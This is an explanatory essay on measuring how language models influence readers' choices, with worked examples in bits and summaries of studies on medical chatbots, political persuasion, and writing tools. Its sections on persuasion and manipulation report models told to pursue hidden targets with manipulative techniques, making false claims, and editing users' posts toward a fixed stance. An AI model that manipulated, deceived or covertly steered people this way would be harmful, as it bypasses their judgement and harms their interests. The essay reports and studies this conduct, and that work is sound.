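In the flat example, let x be a recommendation of A, let x* be a recommendation of B, which serves as the reference, and let z record whether the reader looks up A's reviews. If no hidden factor affects both the reviews and the choice, the natural effects on the probability of taking A are

Direct: Σ [ p(A|x,z) − p(A|x*,z) ] p(z|x*)
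Indirect: Σ p(A|x*,z) [ p(z|x) − p(z|x*) ]

Suppose 60% of readers look up A's reviews after a recommendation of A, and 40% do after a recommendation of B. Readers who have seen the reviews take A with probability 0.65 after a recommendation of A and 0.60 after a recommendation of B. For those who haven't, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35. Overall, the probability of taking A is 0.55 after a recommendation of A and 0.45 after a recommendation of B, as before. The direct and indirect effects are 5 percentage points each, which add up to the total effect of 10.

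The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds his aspirin at what he would have taken without the drug, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug cures him, and his recovery cannot be divided between the two routes because it depends on the combination. The same is true of a reader who acts on a model's advice only after a friend confirms it, and who would not have raised the matter with the friend without that advice.

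Natural effects are also hard to measure. They depend on what the same person would have done both with and without the recommendation, and randomising the recommendation shows only one of these per person. Readers who look up A's reviews may already have been keener on A, which would make the reviews seem more persuasive than they are. An experimenter can find the controlled effect by randomising the reviews as well, but that changes the behaviour being studied.

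Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, express these definitions in bits. They start from the fact that mutual information can be small even when a rare event has a large effect. Winning the lottery changes a person's spending enormously, but hardly anyone wins, so the mutual information between the lottery and people's spending is close to zero. Their specific total effect measures the effect of a single value x of the cause X. It is the relative entropy between the outcome's distribution when somebody sets X to x and its distribution when X takes its usual course. Averaged over all values of X, it equals Ay and Polani's information flow.

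Information flow and specific effect differ greatly for rare replies. If a model recommends A to 99% of readers and B to 1%, the information flow to their choices is 0.0003 bits. The specific effect of recommending B is 0.028 bits, about a hundred times as much. A health chatbot that occasionally tells someone to call an ambulance could therefore have a tiny average flow but a large effect on the few people who receive that reply.

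Schamberg and colleagues also define direct and indirect versions. For the direct effect of recommending A, readers look up the reviews as often as they do after that recommendation, while the recommendation varies as usual. For the indirect effect, the recommendation stays at A and the use of reviews varies as usual. In the flat example, with each flat recommended half the time, both come to 0.0018 bits. The total effect is 0.0072 bits, twice their sum, although in percentage points the two effects were equal and added up exactly to the total. Bits grow with the square of the effect, so half the effect gives about a quarter of the bits.

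For a reader who chooses her own sources, the natural effects fit best, because they are defined with her consulting those sources as she really would. Percentage points are the better unit for dividing the effect between routes, at least when the routes don't interact. The controlled effect is right for someone who can decide what else the reader sees, such as a clinic that gives every patient the same leaflet. The model can't influence a reader through sources she consulted before talking to it, so it is sensible to compare readers who had already seen the same things.

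### A chain measured in a hospital

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, followed a chain of this kind at a large public hospital in Sichuan province, China, from 2 June to 3 July 2025. Patients there book specialists without seeing a family doctor first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Chen and colleagues picked 117 of the 179 outpatient physicians at random. For a random half of the online appointments with those physicians, the hospital sent the patient a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. Patients of the other 62 physicians never got a link. The main analysis compares 5,828 completed visits with a link and 5,838 without one, all to the 117 physicians.

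In the conversation logs, the chatbot's advice strongly favored diagnostic tests. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine and 7.8% for antibiotics. Patients seldom brought these subjects up. They mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to developers' fear of legal liability. When they gave the patients' opening messages to six other language models, all six also recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. That spread is good evidence that developers' choices affect the advice, since medical evidence alone would not produce such different answers, but it is weaker evidence about developers' motives. Part of the spread comes from the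 method, which counts phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations.

The physicians' decisions shifted in the same direction as the advice. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. Prescriptions of traditional medicine fell by 2.2 points and antibiotics by 1.5. Total spending did not change detectably. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this result disappears when the analysis allows for similarities between visits to the same physician.

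These figures describe the effect of sending the link. Most patients ignored it, and the logs record use of the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17%. If the link made no difference to the patients who ignored it, the whole effect must come from those who used it:

effect of access = share who use it × effect of use
4.6 points ≈ 0.17 × 27 points

Out of 1,000 visits with a link, about 170 involved the chatbot. There were also 46 fewer visits with a prescription than in 1,000 visits without a link. Dividing 46 by 170 gives a reduction of 27 percentage points for visits that involved the chatbot. The same calculation for tests turns a difference of 2.7 points into 16. Comparing patients who used the chatbot with those who didn't would not have isolated its effect, because users were younger and more often male, employed and new to the hospital. The 27-point estimate applies to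 patients like them, and the trial gives no estimate for patients who would never open the link.

The assumption behind the division is plausible but not certain. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the tool, which could have led some of them to prepare for the visit in other ways.

Low take-up makes the effect about six times smaller in percentage points, but it makes the information flow about 23 times smaller. The flow from access to prescription is about 0.003 bits per visit. If users would otherwise have received prescriptions as often as the patients without a link, 89% of the time, and a random half of them used the chatbot, the flow from use to prescription would be about 0.07 bits.

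A patient can't write her own prescription, so this effect passed through the physician. Chen and colleagues did not tell the physicians about the experiment. Of the chatbot users who answered a survey, 81% said they had told their physician about the chatbot, though only 13% of all patients responded. Patients with a link were also less likely to say they intended to follow the physician's advice fully (84.5% versus 90%), but hospital records show no difference in how many bought the prescribed medicines or completed the tests. Measuring stated intentions alone would have shown an effect that these records do not confirm.

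How much patients' new ideas affected their care depended on the physician. Among physicians who said that patients' outside medical knowledge was "very helpful", access reduced prescribing by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. For other physicians, the figures were 3.5 points and less than 1. Physicians who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations changed their practice less. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent in this group, but their estimates still show prescribing falling by about 3 points, roughly half the fall among other physicians. They measured these attitudes after the experiment, so a month of seeing better-prepared patients might have changed the physicians' answers.

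Prescribing records from before the trial don't have this problem. Physicians who had prescribed traditional medicine more than was typical in their department had more prescriptions that a patient's question could change. Access lowered their prescriptions of it by 2.8 points, compared with only half a point among the other physicians.

The trial can't show whether physicians ordered tests because patients asked for them or to protect themselves against complaints from patients who seemed well informed. Chen and colleagues think requests are the more likely explanation, because testing increased most among physicians who welcomed patients' input. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that also varied what patients asked for.

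Patients without a link provide a test of whether the influence spread beyond the people who used the chatbot. If physicians had learned something from chatbot users and applied it to everyone, patients without a link would have received different care from the 117 physicians who saw patients with one than from the 62 who never did. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits, and the two groups of physicians practised alike again as soon as the trial ended. The evidence from the patients' own later visits is less clear. Between October and December 2025, those who had received a link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, a marginally significant result, but the effect on prescribing had disappeared.

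Spillover was absent in a setting where only about one in twelve visits to the 117 physicians involved the chatbot. If most of a physician's patients arrived with a chatbot's advice, the physician might well treat the others differently.

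## Persuasion, advice and the reader's own judgement

The hospital trial showed that a chatbot's recommendations can change what happens to patients, but the same change could come from text aimed at a target that existed before the reader said anything, or from text that depends on the reader's question and the facts. For example, a letting agent who earns a commission on flat A recommends it to everybody, while a friend who knows flats A and B asks the reader about her commute and her dog and recommends whichever flat suits her. If the friend also recommends flat A, the reader's choice doesn't show whose advice she followed.

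To put numbers on this, suppose that each flat suits half of all readers, and that an operator tosses a coin for each reader to decide which flat it would like to fill. The coin sets the target. A model that acts as a persuader always recommends the target, and one that acts as an adviser always recommends the flat that suits the reader:

| | Flat A suits the reader | Flat B suits the reader |
|---|---|---|
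| **The target is A** | Persuader: A. Adviser: A | Persuader: A. Adviser: B |
| **The target is B** | Persuader: B. Adviser: A | Persuader: B. Adviser: B |

Suppose also that readers follow any recommendation 80% of the time, and would choose at random without one. Out of 1,000 readers, the adviser leads 800 to the flat that suits them, against 500 who would have found it by chance. Both landlords still get about 500 tenants each, so neither would notice that anything had happened. In bits, the two models compare as follows:

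| Information shared between | Persuader | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the choice | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| The target and the choice | 0.278 bits | 0 bits |
| The reader's needs and the choice | 0 bits | 0.278 bits |

Real advisers rarely base every recommendation on the reader's needs. If the adviser recommends the operator's target in one reply out of twenty, regardless of what the reader needs, the mutual information between the target and the reader's choice is about 0.0006 bits. Changing the target from A to B then shifts 30 readers in 1,000 from A to B. The advice still leads 285 more readers in 1,000 to the flat that suits them than chance would.

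A measure computed only from recommendations and choices gives both models 0.278 bits, because each combination of recommendation and choice occurs as often with one model as with the other. Randomising the recommendations doesn't distinguish them either, since readers respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever model it comes from. The models differ in what their recommendations depend on, which one can test without human readers by changing the target in the operator's instructions, keeping the reader's question the same, and comparing the replies. By the data processing inequality, the choice can't carry more information about the target than the recommendation does, so if changing the target doesn't change the replies, the target has no influence through them, however closely readers follow the recommendations.

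Suppose readers use their own judgement, following a recommendation 90% of the time when it suits them and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The adviser's recommendations then match the readers' choices 90% of the time, which gives 0.531 bits, and the persuader's match 75% of the time, which gives 0.189 bits. Anyone who treated a high score as a warning sign would therefore investigate the honest adviser before the persuader.

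### Persuaders with an assigned target

Researchers who study persuasion choose the target position, so their results show how far readers move toward it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Their agreement ended 9.4 points higher on average than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have raised agreement by an estimated 15.9 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

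Giving the model details about the participant, such as their initial rating and their reasons for it, increased the persuasive effect by only 0.4 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. These instructions also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under these instructions and 78% of the time under others.

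*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with elite debaters and professional canvassers, using 18,978 conversations from four experiments. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about something neutral, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised agreement by 6.9 points, and the models raised it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

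The models' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A model held to roughly the debaters' length and pace made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against the models. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

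The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to explain what donations achieve, gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who first talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors had a new chance to give about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation made a detectable difference. A measurement taken just after a conversation is therefore weak evidence about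 a vote or a lease many months later.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with a model to a video from a human campaign. The study asked participants whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. The conversations raised the share who agreed by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so part of the gap may reflect the extra time people spent on the subject. Instructing models to use information made no clear difference overall and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive, which suggests that adding facts is not a reliable way to persuade people.

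As in the flat example, even a 20-point effect near even odds amounts to no more than about 0.029 bits.

### Conversations without a target

Most people who ask a model about politics aren't using one that has been told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models. A randomly chosen quarter discussed travel, and the rest discussed one of 12 topics, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots. The study encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and didn't assign the model a side.

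They compared the conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views before and after studying balanced briefing material, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning competing experts. Four such polls had covered the same 65 policy proposals. Conversations with the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had (p = 0.02 for proposals on American politics and 0.01 for proposals on chatbots). The travel conversations showed no such association. About 44% of those who discussed the policies said the conversation had changed their views.

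The resemblance has limits. Participants' opinions moved closer together in the polls. After the conversations with models they were slightly further apart, though the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views would have, but did not test this.

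They also warn that similar changes in opinion can have different causes. A model with a hidden target could pass the comparison if that target happened to match the result of deliberation. Still, no single operator had set a direction for all six models, and their effects on opinion were very similar. The most likely explanation is that the models gave people much the same facts and arguments. Similar biases from similar training could also produce similar effects, though agreement with the polls makes this less likely.

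Advice can also leave behaviour unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and stated their opinions more often. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

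The model in the fundraising experiment had a target and matching instructions, which may explain why donations rose. Advisers with no common target could lead some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged, like the number of tenants in the flat example. The average would also stay the same if the advice influenced nobody. A rating of how convincing an adviser is can't replace a record of what people then do.

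### How often readers follow advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The share was still above 60% for advice that Luettgau and colleagues rated as high-stakes.

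In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference is 16 percentage points. Neither 75.6% nor 16 points is the share of people whose behaviour the model changed. The first figure includes people who would have gone for walks or updated their CVs anyway, and the second compares advice about serious problems with advice about pastimes. Both rely on what participants reported. At follow-up, the well-being of people who had received advice about serious problems was not detectably better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

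One way to avoid these problems is to give people different recommendations and compare their decisions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, did this with 400 South Korean employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their choice. Both portfolios came from OpenAI models given the same product information, but one was riskier and more concentrated. Participants knew that an AI system had produced the recommendation but not which model.

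Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the risky one. The average final positions of the two groups would have been 1 apart if everyone had copied the recommendation they saw, and 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. The measured distance was about 0.37, so roughly 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's decisions.

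Most participants took the advice into account without adopting it. After seeing a recommendation, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. If four-fifths of people move halfway, the average shift is about 40%, close to the measured figure. The risky recommendation led people to take more risk, but Choi and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in return relative to risk.

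A short explanation of the portfolio did not change how closely people followed it. Reasons do seem to matter in other settings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. Bad moral arguments may be easier to recognise than bad arguments about volatility.

The pension recommendations fit neither column of the earlier tables. Every participant in a group received the same portfolio, so the recommendation did not depend on the reader, but nobody had set out to make pensioners take more risk. The difference came from the models' own fixed tendencies, which work like a target even though no one chose them. The hospital chatbot's tilt towards tests may have come from the same kind of tendency.

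### Does a free decision break the chain?

Some would object to counting any of these decisions as the model's influence, since in every case a person made up their own mind. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic version of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. As the flames are dying, another man deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the blaze and the smoker did not, but that the smoker would have caused the damage if a breeze had revived the fire instead.

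They were writing about how courts and ordinary speakers assign responsibility between people. Someone who applied their principle to a language model could argue as follows:

1. If a person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts, earlier conduct by somebody else does not cause the results of that act.
2. A reader who signs a lease after reading a model's recommendation acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts.
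3. So the recommendation does not cause the lease.
4. An agent's reach extends only to what it causes.
5. So the lease lies outside the model's reach.

The principle about free acts is attractive in the case of the fire because the man with the petrol had his own purpose, and the smoker gave him only an opportunity. A recommendation is more closely connected to what a reader does, because it is often part of her reason for signing. Hart and Honoré recognised this difference and discussed persuading, ordering and advising separately, as relations in which one person's words become part of another's reasons. They accepted that someone who induces a wrongful act can be responsible for it even though the other person chose to commit it. They expected an inducer to intend the act, but made an exception for someone who merely advises it. So even on their account, words can influence what happens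 through another person's free decision, though they would hesitate to call this causing.

Readers' choices still depend on the recommendation. In the earlier example, recommending flat A instead of flat B leads 100 more readers in 1,000 to take A, however freely each of them decides. A defender of the argument can reply that dependence is too common to single out a cause, since the lease also depends on the builder who put up the flat and on the reader having been born. Hart and Honoré's principle was meant to pick out causes from among such conditions. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to name the cause of a single lease. But measuring reach only requires varying the recommendation, holding those other conditions fixed, and recording the difference, so there is no need to choose among them.

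The evidence for the claim about the reader's own state of mind is mixed. The pension participants seem to have decided deliberately, since they weighed the advice against their first choice and kept much of that choice. It is less clear that readers know the relevant facts. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A reader who signs a lease because a model told her the wrong rent may decide freely and after long thought, but she doesn't know the relevant facts, so the principle would not exclude her lease from the model's influence.

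The principle also does not apply when no person makes the decision. If a program acts on a category from a model, no free act intervenes and the model's effect counts in full. Sending the same category to a clerk who thinks about it would reduce the model's reach to zero, even if the clerk always agreed.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent's reach extends only to what it causes, in Hart and Honoré's sense. That rule excludes what a well-informed person chose for herself, which makes sense when deciding whom to blame. But it gives strange results when measuring how much would change if the model's replies were different. A health chatbot that gave patients accurate advice, which they sensibly followed, would have no reach, while one that misled the same number of patients would have a great deal. The company running the accurate chatbot would still want to know how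 many people its advice will send to the clinic.

### Influence through another agent's policy

Research on groups of software agents takes the opposite view of the intervening decision. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, wanted agents that learn to work together without becoming too used to their training partners. An agent that expects its partner always to turn left may collide with a new partner that turns right. They therefore rewarded agents for reacting to each other, using a version of a measure called transfer empowerment. For two agents k and j it is

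𝓔(k→j) = max over ω of I(aᵏₜ ; aʲₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Here aᵏₜ is agent k's current action, aʲₜ₊₁ is agent j's next action, and sₜ is the current state of their surroundings. The maximum is over ω, the ways k could choose its actions. The formula is a channel capacity, as in ordinary empowerment, but the channel's output is agent j's next action.

Agent j controls its own actions, so k can affect them only through what j perceives and how j's policy responds. Van der Heiden and colleagues set out to measure this dependence on j's policy. Their measure, empowerment, would be zero if j ignored k. In training, they adjusted j's policy to increase it. In simulated tasks, agents that received empowerment as an extra reward earned more from the task itself.

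With the model as k and the reader as j, transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from recommendation to choice. It is 0.0072 bits for the readers in the first example and 0.278 bits for those who follow 80% of recommendations. Two related measures would give different values. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed ending the channel at the other agent's sensors. The capacity would then be thousands of bits for a page of text that the reader looked at and ignored. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues proposed the mutual information that the agents' actual behaviour produces, which is zero for a model that always recommends A.

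Transfer empowerment is better suited to a reader's decisions than either, but it ignores the sender's actual purpose. It takes a maximum over everything the sender could do, so the letting agent and the friend get the same score. The score measures how responsive the reader is, and contrary readers score as high as obedient ones. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task's own reward to distinguish good reactions from bad ones, but no such reward exists for ordinary readers of a chatbot.

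### How the text treats the reader's reasoning

Neither a reader's choice nor her responsiveness shows whether she used her judgement, so we also need to describe how the text affected that judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

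Both persuaders and advisers can respect a reader's judgement or bypass it. A letting agent on commission can describe flat A accurately and leave the reader to weigh it up. An adviser who has correctly worked out that flat B suits the reader can frighten her into taking it with an invented story about burglaries at flat A.

A manipulative text can influence readers' choices as much as a fair one while making those choices depend less on the readers' own needs. In the flat example, one persuader's readers follow its recommendation 90% of the time when it suits them and 60% when it doesn't. Suppose the persuader begins to hide the facts that let them tell the difference, and they now follow 75% of its recommendations either way. Recommendation and choice match as often as before, so they still share 0.189 bits. But the information that the readers' needs share with their choices falls from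 0.066 bits to zero, and out of 1,000 readers, the number who end up in the flat that doesn't suit them rises from 350 to 500.

An experimenter could look for this by giving people good and bad recommendations at random and checking whether they follow the good ones more often. The existing evidence is only indirect. In conversations with expert persuaders and models, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that readers had little chance to tell them apart in a fast conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information in their large study of political persuasion, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. People seem to accept false claims easily, but those claims don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive.

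Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Bypassing someone's reasoning wrongs them even if they do what they would have done anyway, while harm in the outcome requires that the attempt succeed and leave them worse off. Because the two need different measurements, the researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages to assess the process and recorded changes in beliefs and behaviour, including commitments of money, to assess the outcome.

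Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques to reach a hidden goal. In another they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The model used manipulation when told to, and it changed what participants believed and did. But how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed.

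Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effect of a conversation's manipulative parts from the effect of its fair ones. A count of manipulative cues and a measurement of the model's influence would be poor substitutes for each other.

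## Influence that continues past the reader

A model's influence can continue after the reader has decided. A reader who chose flat A on a model's advice may recommend the building to a colleague who has never used the model, or paste the model's description of the neighbourhood into a post that hundreds of people see. If the reader's letting agency runs software that reads the model's answers, the software may book a viewing without the model having to convince anyone.

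### Text that people publish as their own

Many people publish text that a model has written or edited for them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues measured how this changes the opinions that others see in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They took short Twitter posts that earlier researchers had labelled as in favour or against on six topics, including abortion, feminism and climate change. They instructed nine language models to improve the posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) jointly scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

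The edits moved the scores in consistent directions. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models mostly did the same. These results leave out posts that changed sides, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted those separately. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and fewer than 1% of the posts in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19% and under 1%. Some of these reversals look like missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about cracking ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but a model rewrote it as a sincere warning with a call for climate action.

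The models' stated opinions only roughly predicted their edits (the correlation was 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favorable views when asked but edited posts to be less favorable to it.

One weakness is that programs did the scoring. Language models tend to write cheerfully, and a classifier that mistook cheerfulness for support would produce much the same pattern. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that adding an ideological viewpoint to a model's instructions shifted the scores in the expected direction, which suggests that the scores at least partly reflect opinion.

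*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a British study in which human readers judged the text. In the main experiment, 1,501 people gave their views on political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. One of three models then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100, and 7.8 points more confident, when a model had helped.

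Other readers then rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The paragraphs written with a model's help moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the unaided ones did. The whole advantage came from paragraphs in which the model had greatly changed how the writer came across.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found a distortion towards one side of each topic, which moves the average position. Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed more extreme on whichever side they were already on. If a population is evenly divided and both sides move outward by the same amount, the gap between them widens but the average stays the same.

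Both results depend on people publishing what the model gives them. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but those writers edited the text no more often than writers who saw no warning.

### How an edit spreads through a network

To work out the effect of such edits on a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model of opinion that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1. In every round, people see what their contacts post and update their opinions:

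xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and yⱼ(t) is the opinion that others see in j's posts. Without a model in between, yⱼ(t) is simply j's opinion. If a model edits every post, the simplest version is

yⱼ(t) = m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged, and m is the weight that the original opinion keeps. When m is 0.8, each edit moves a post a fifth of the way towards ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, whom everybody in the network listens to.

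Suppose the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once and nobody influenced anybody else. The average opinion on display would shift by

one-off bias = (1 − m)(ν − average starting opinion)

When people do influence each other, the bias builds up. If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's influence on others adds up to the same total, the average opinion eventually shifts by

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

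With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, a neutral point of 0.7 and an average starting opinion of 0.45 (slightly against), the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 1.59, so the long-run shift is about 0.08, which moves the average opinion to 0.53 (slightly in favour).

The extra 0.03 builds up over repeated rounds. People give the posts they see a weight of 0.7, so the edits shift the average by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in the first round. In the second round, people write from opinions that have already shifted. The edits preserve 0.8 of that shift and readers give it a weight of 0.7, so 0.56 of it carries over, and the edits add another 0.035. The average rises from 0.45 to 0.485, 0.505 and 0.516 over the first three rounds, and the total shift approaches 0.035 / (1 − 0.56) = 0.08.

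The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Long-run shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Above a stubbornness of about 0.44, the network dampens the bias instead of amplifying it.

The shift would also fade if the editing stopped. People would drift back to their starting opinions, and after five rounds only about 0.01 of the 0.08 would remain. That fits the experiments in which most of the persuasion from a single conversation had faded some months later. Those experiments are less informative about a writing tool that people use every day, because it keeps applying its bias.

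Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process without the simplifications, on a real map of who follows whom among about 81,000 Twitter users. They replaced the straight-line formula with the edits they had measured for Gemma, and let only some users adopt the tool. In one set of runs, 40% of users started leaning in favour of abortion and 60% against. Without the tool, the average opinion stayed against abortion, but it became more favourable as more users adopted the tool.

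With 60% of users adopting, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, depending on how stubborn users were and how evenly they were divided at the start. In the simple formula, a factor that large requires a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give hardly any weight to their own starting view.

These results come from a simulation on a real network. Tsirtsis and colleagues drew the users' opinions and stubbornness at random, and assumed that adopters let the tool edit their posts in every round and that readers take an edited post at face value. Nobody has measured an amplification factor on a working platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study with real users. LinkedIn, their main example of a platform with such a tool, has since withdrawn it.

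A study of Grok, xAI's language model, offers some evidence of how far a model's public statements spread. Users of X (formerly Twitter) can call on Grok to answer in public threads. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 such threads from 2025 and found that people often asked Grok to settle political arguments. Within the same thread, Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies did.

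Migliarini and colleagues conclude that users treat Grok as a tool and not as a peer. Their numbers are harder to interpret as a measure of influence, because an answer that settles an argument also ends the thread. Reposts are more relevant because they bring a text to new readers. Grok's replies averaged 3.7 reposts and people's replies averaged 4.0, a difference within the margin of error.

### Larger effects without more bits

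An amplification factor above 1 does not violate the data processing inequality, because that theorem limits how many bits of information about the model's output can survive downstream, but not how large the output's effects can be.

Suppose an operator tosses a coin to choose between two versions of the editing tool, with neutral points of 0.7 and 0.2. Their one-off biases are 0.05 and −0.05, and the average opinion ends at 0.53 or 0.37, respectively. Anyone who learns the average can tell which version is running, so the average carries 1 bit of information about the choice. If people were less stubborn, with λ at 0.1, the average would end at 0.61 or 0.29. The gap between the two outcomes would double from 0.16 to 0.32, but the average would still carry 1 bit.

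The average also gives more information about the version than any one person's opinion would. This is also consistent with the inequality, because the average depends on everyone's posts, not just that person's.

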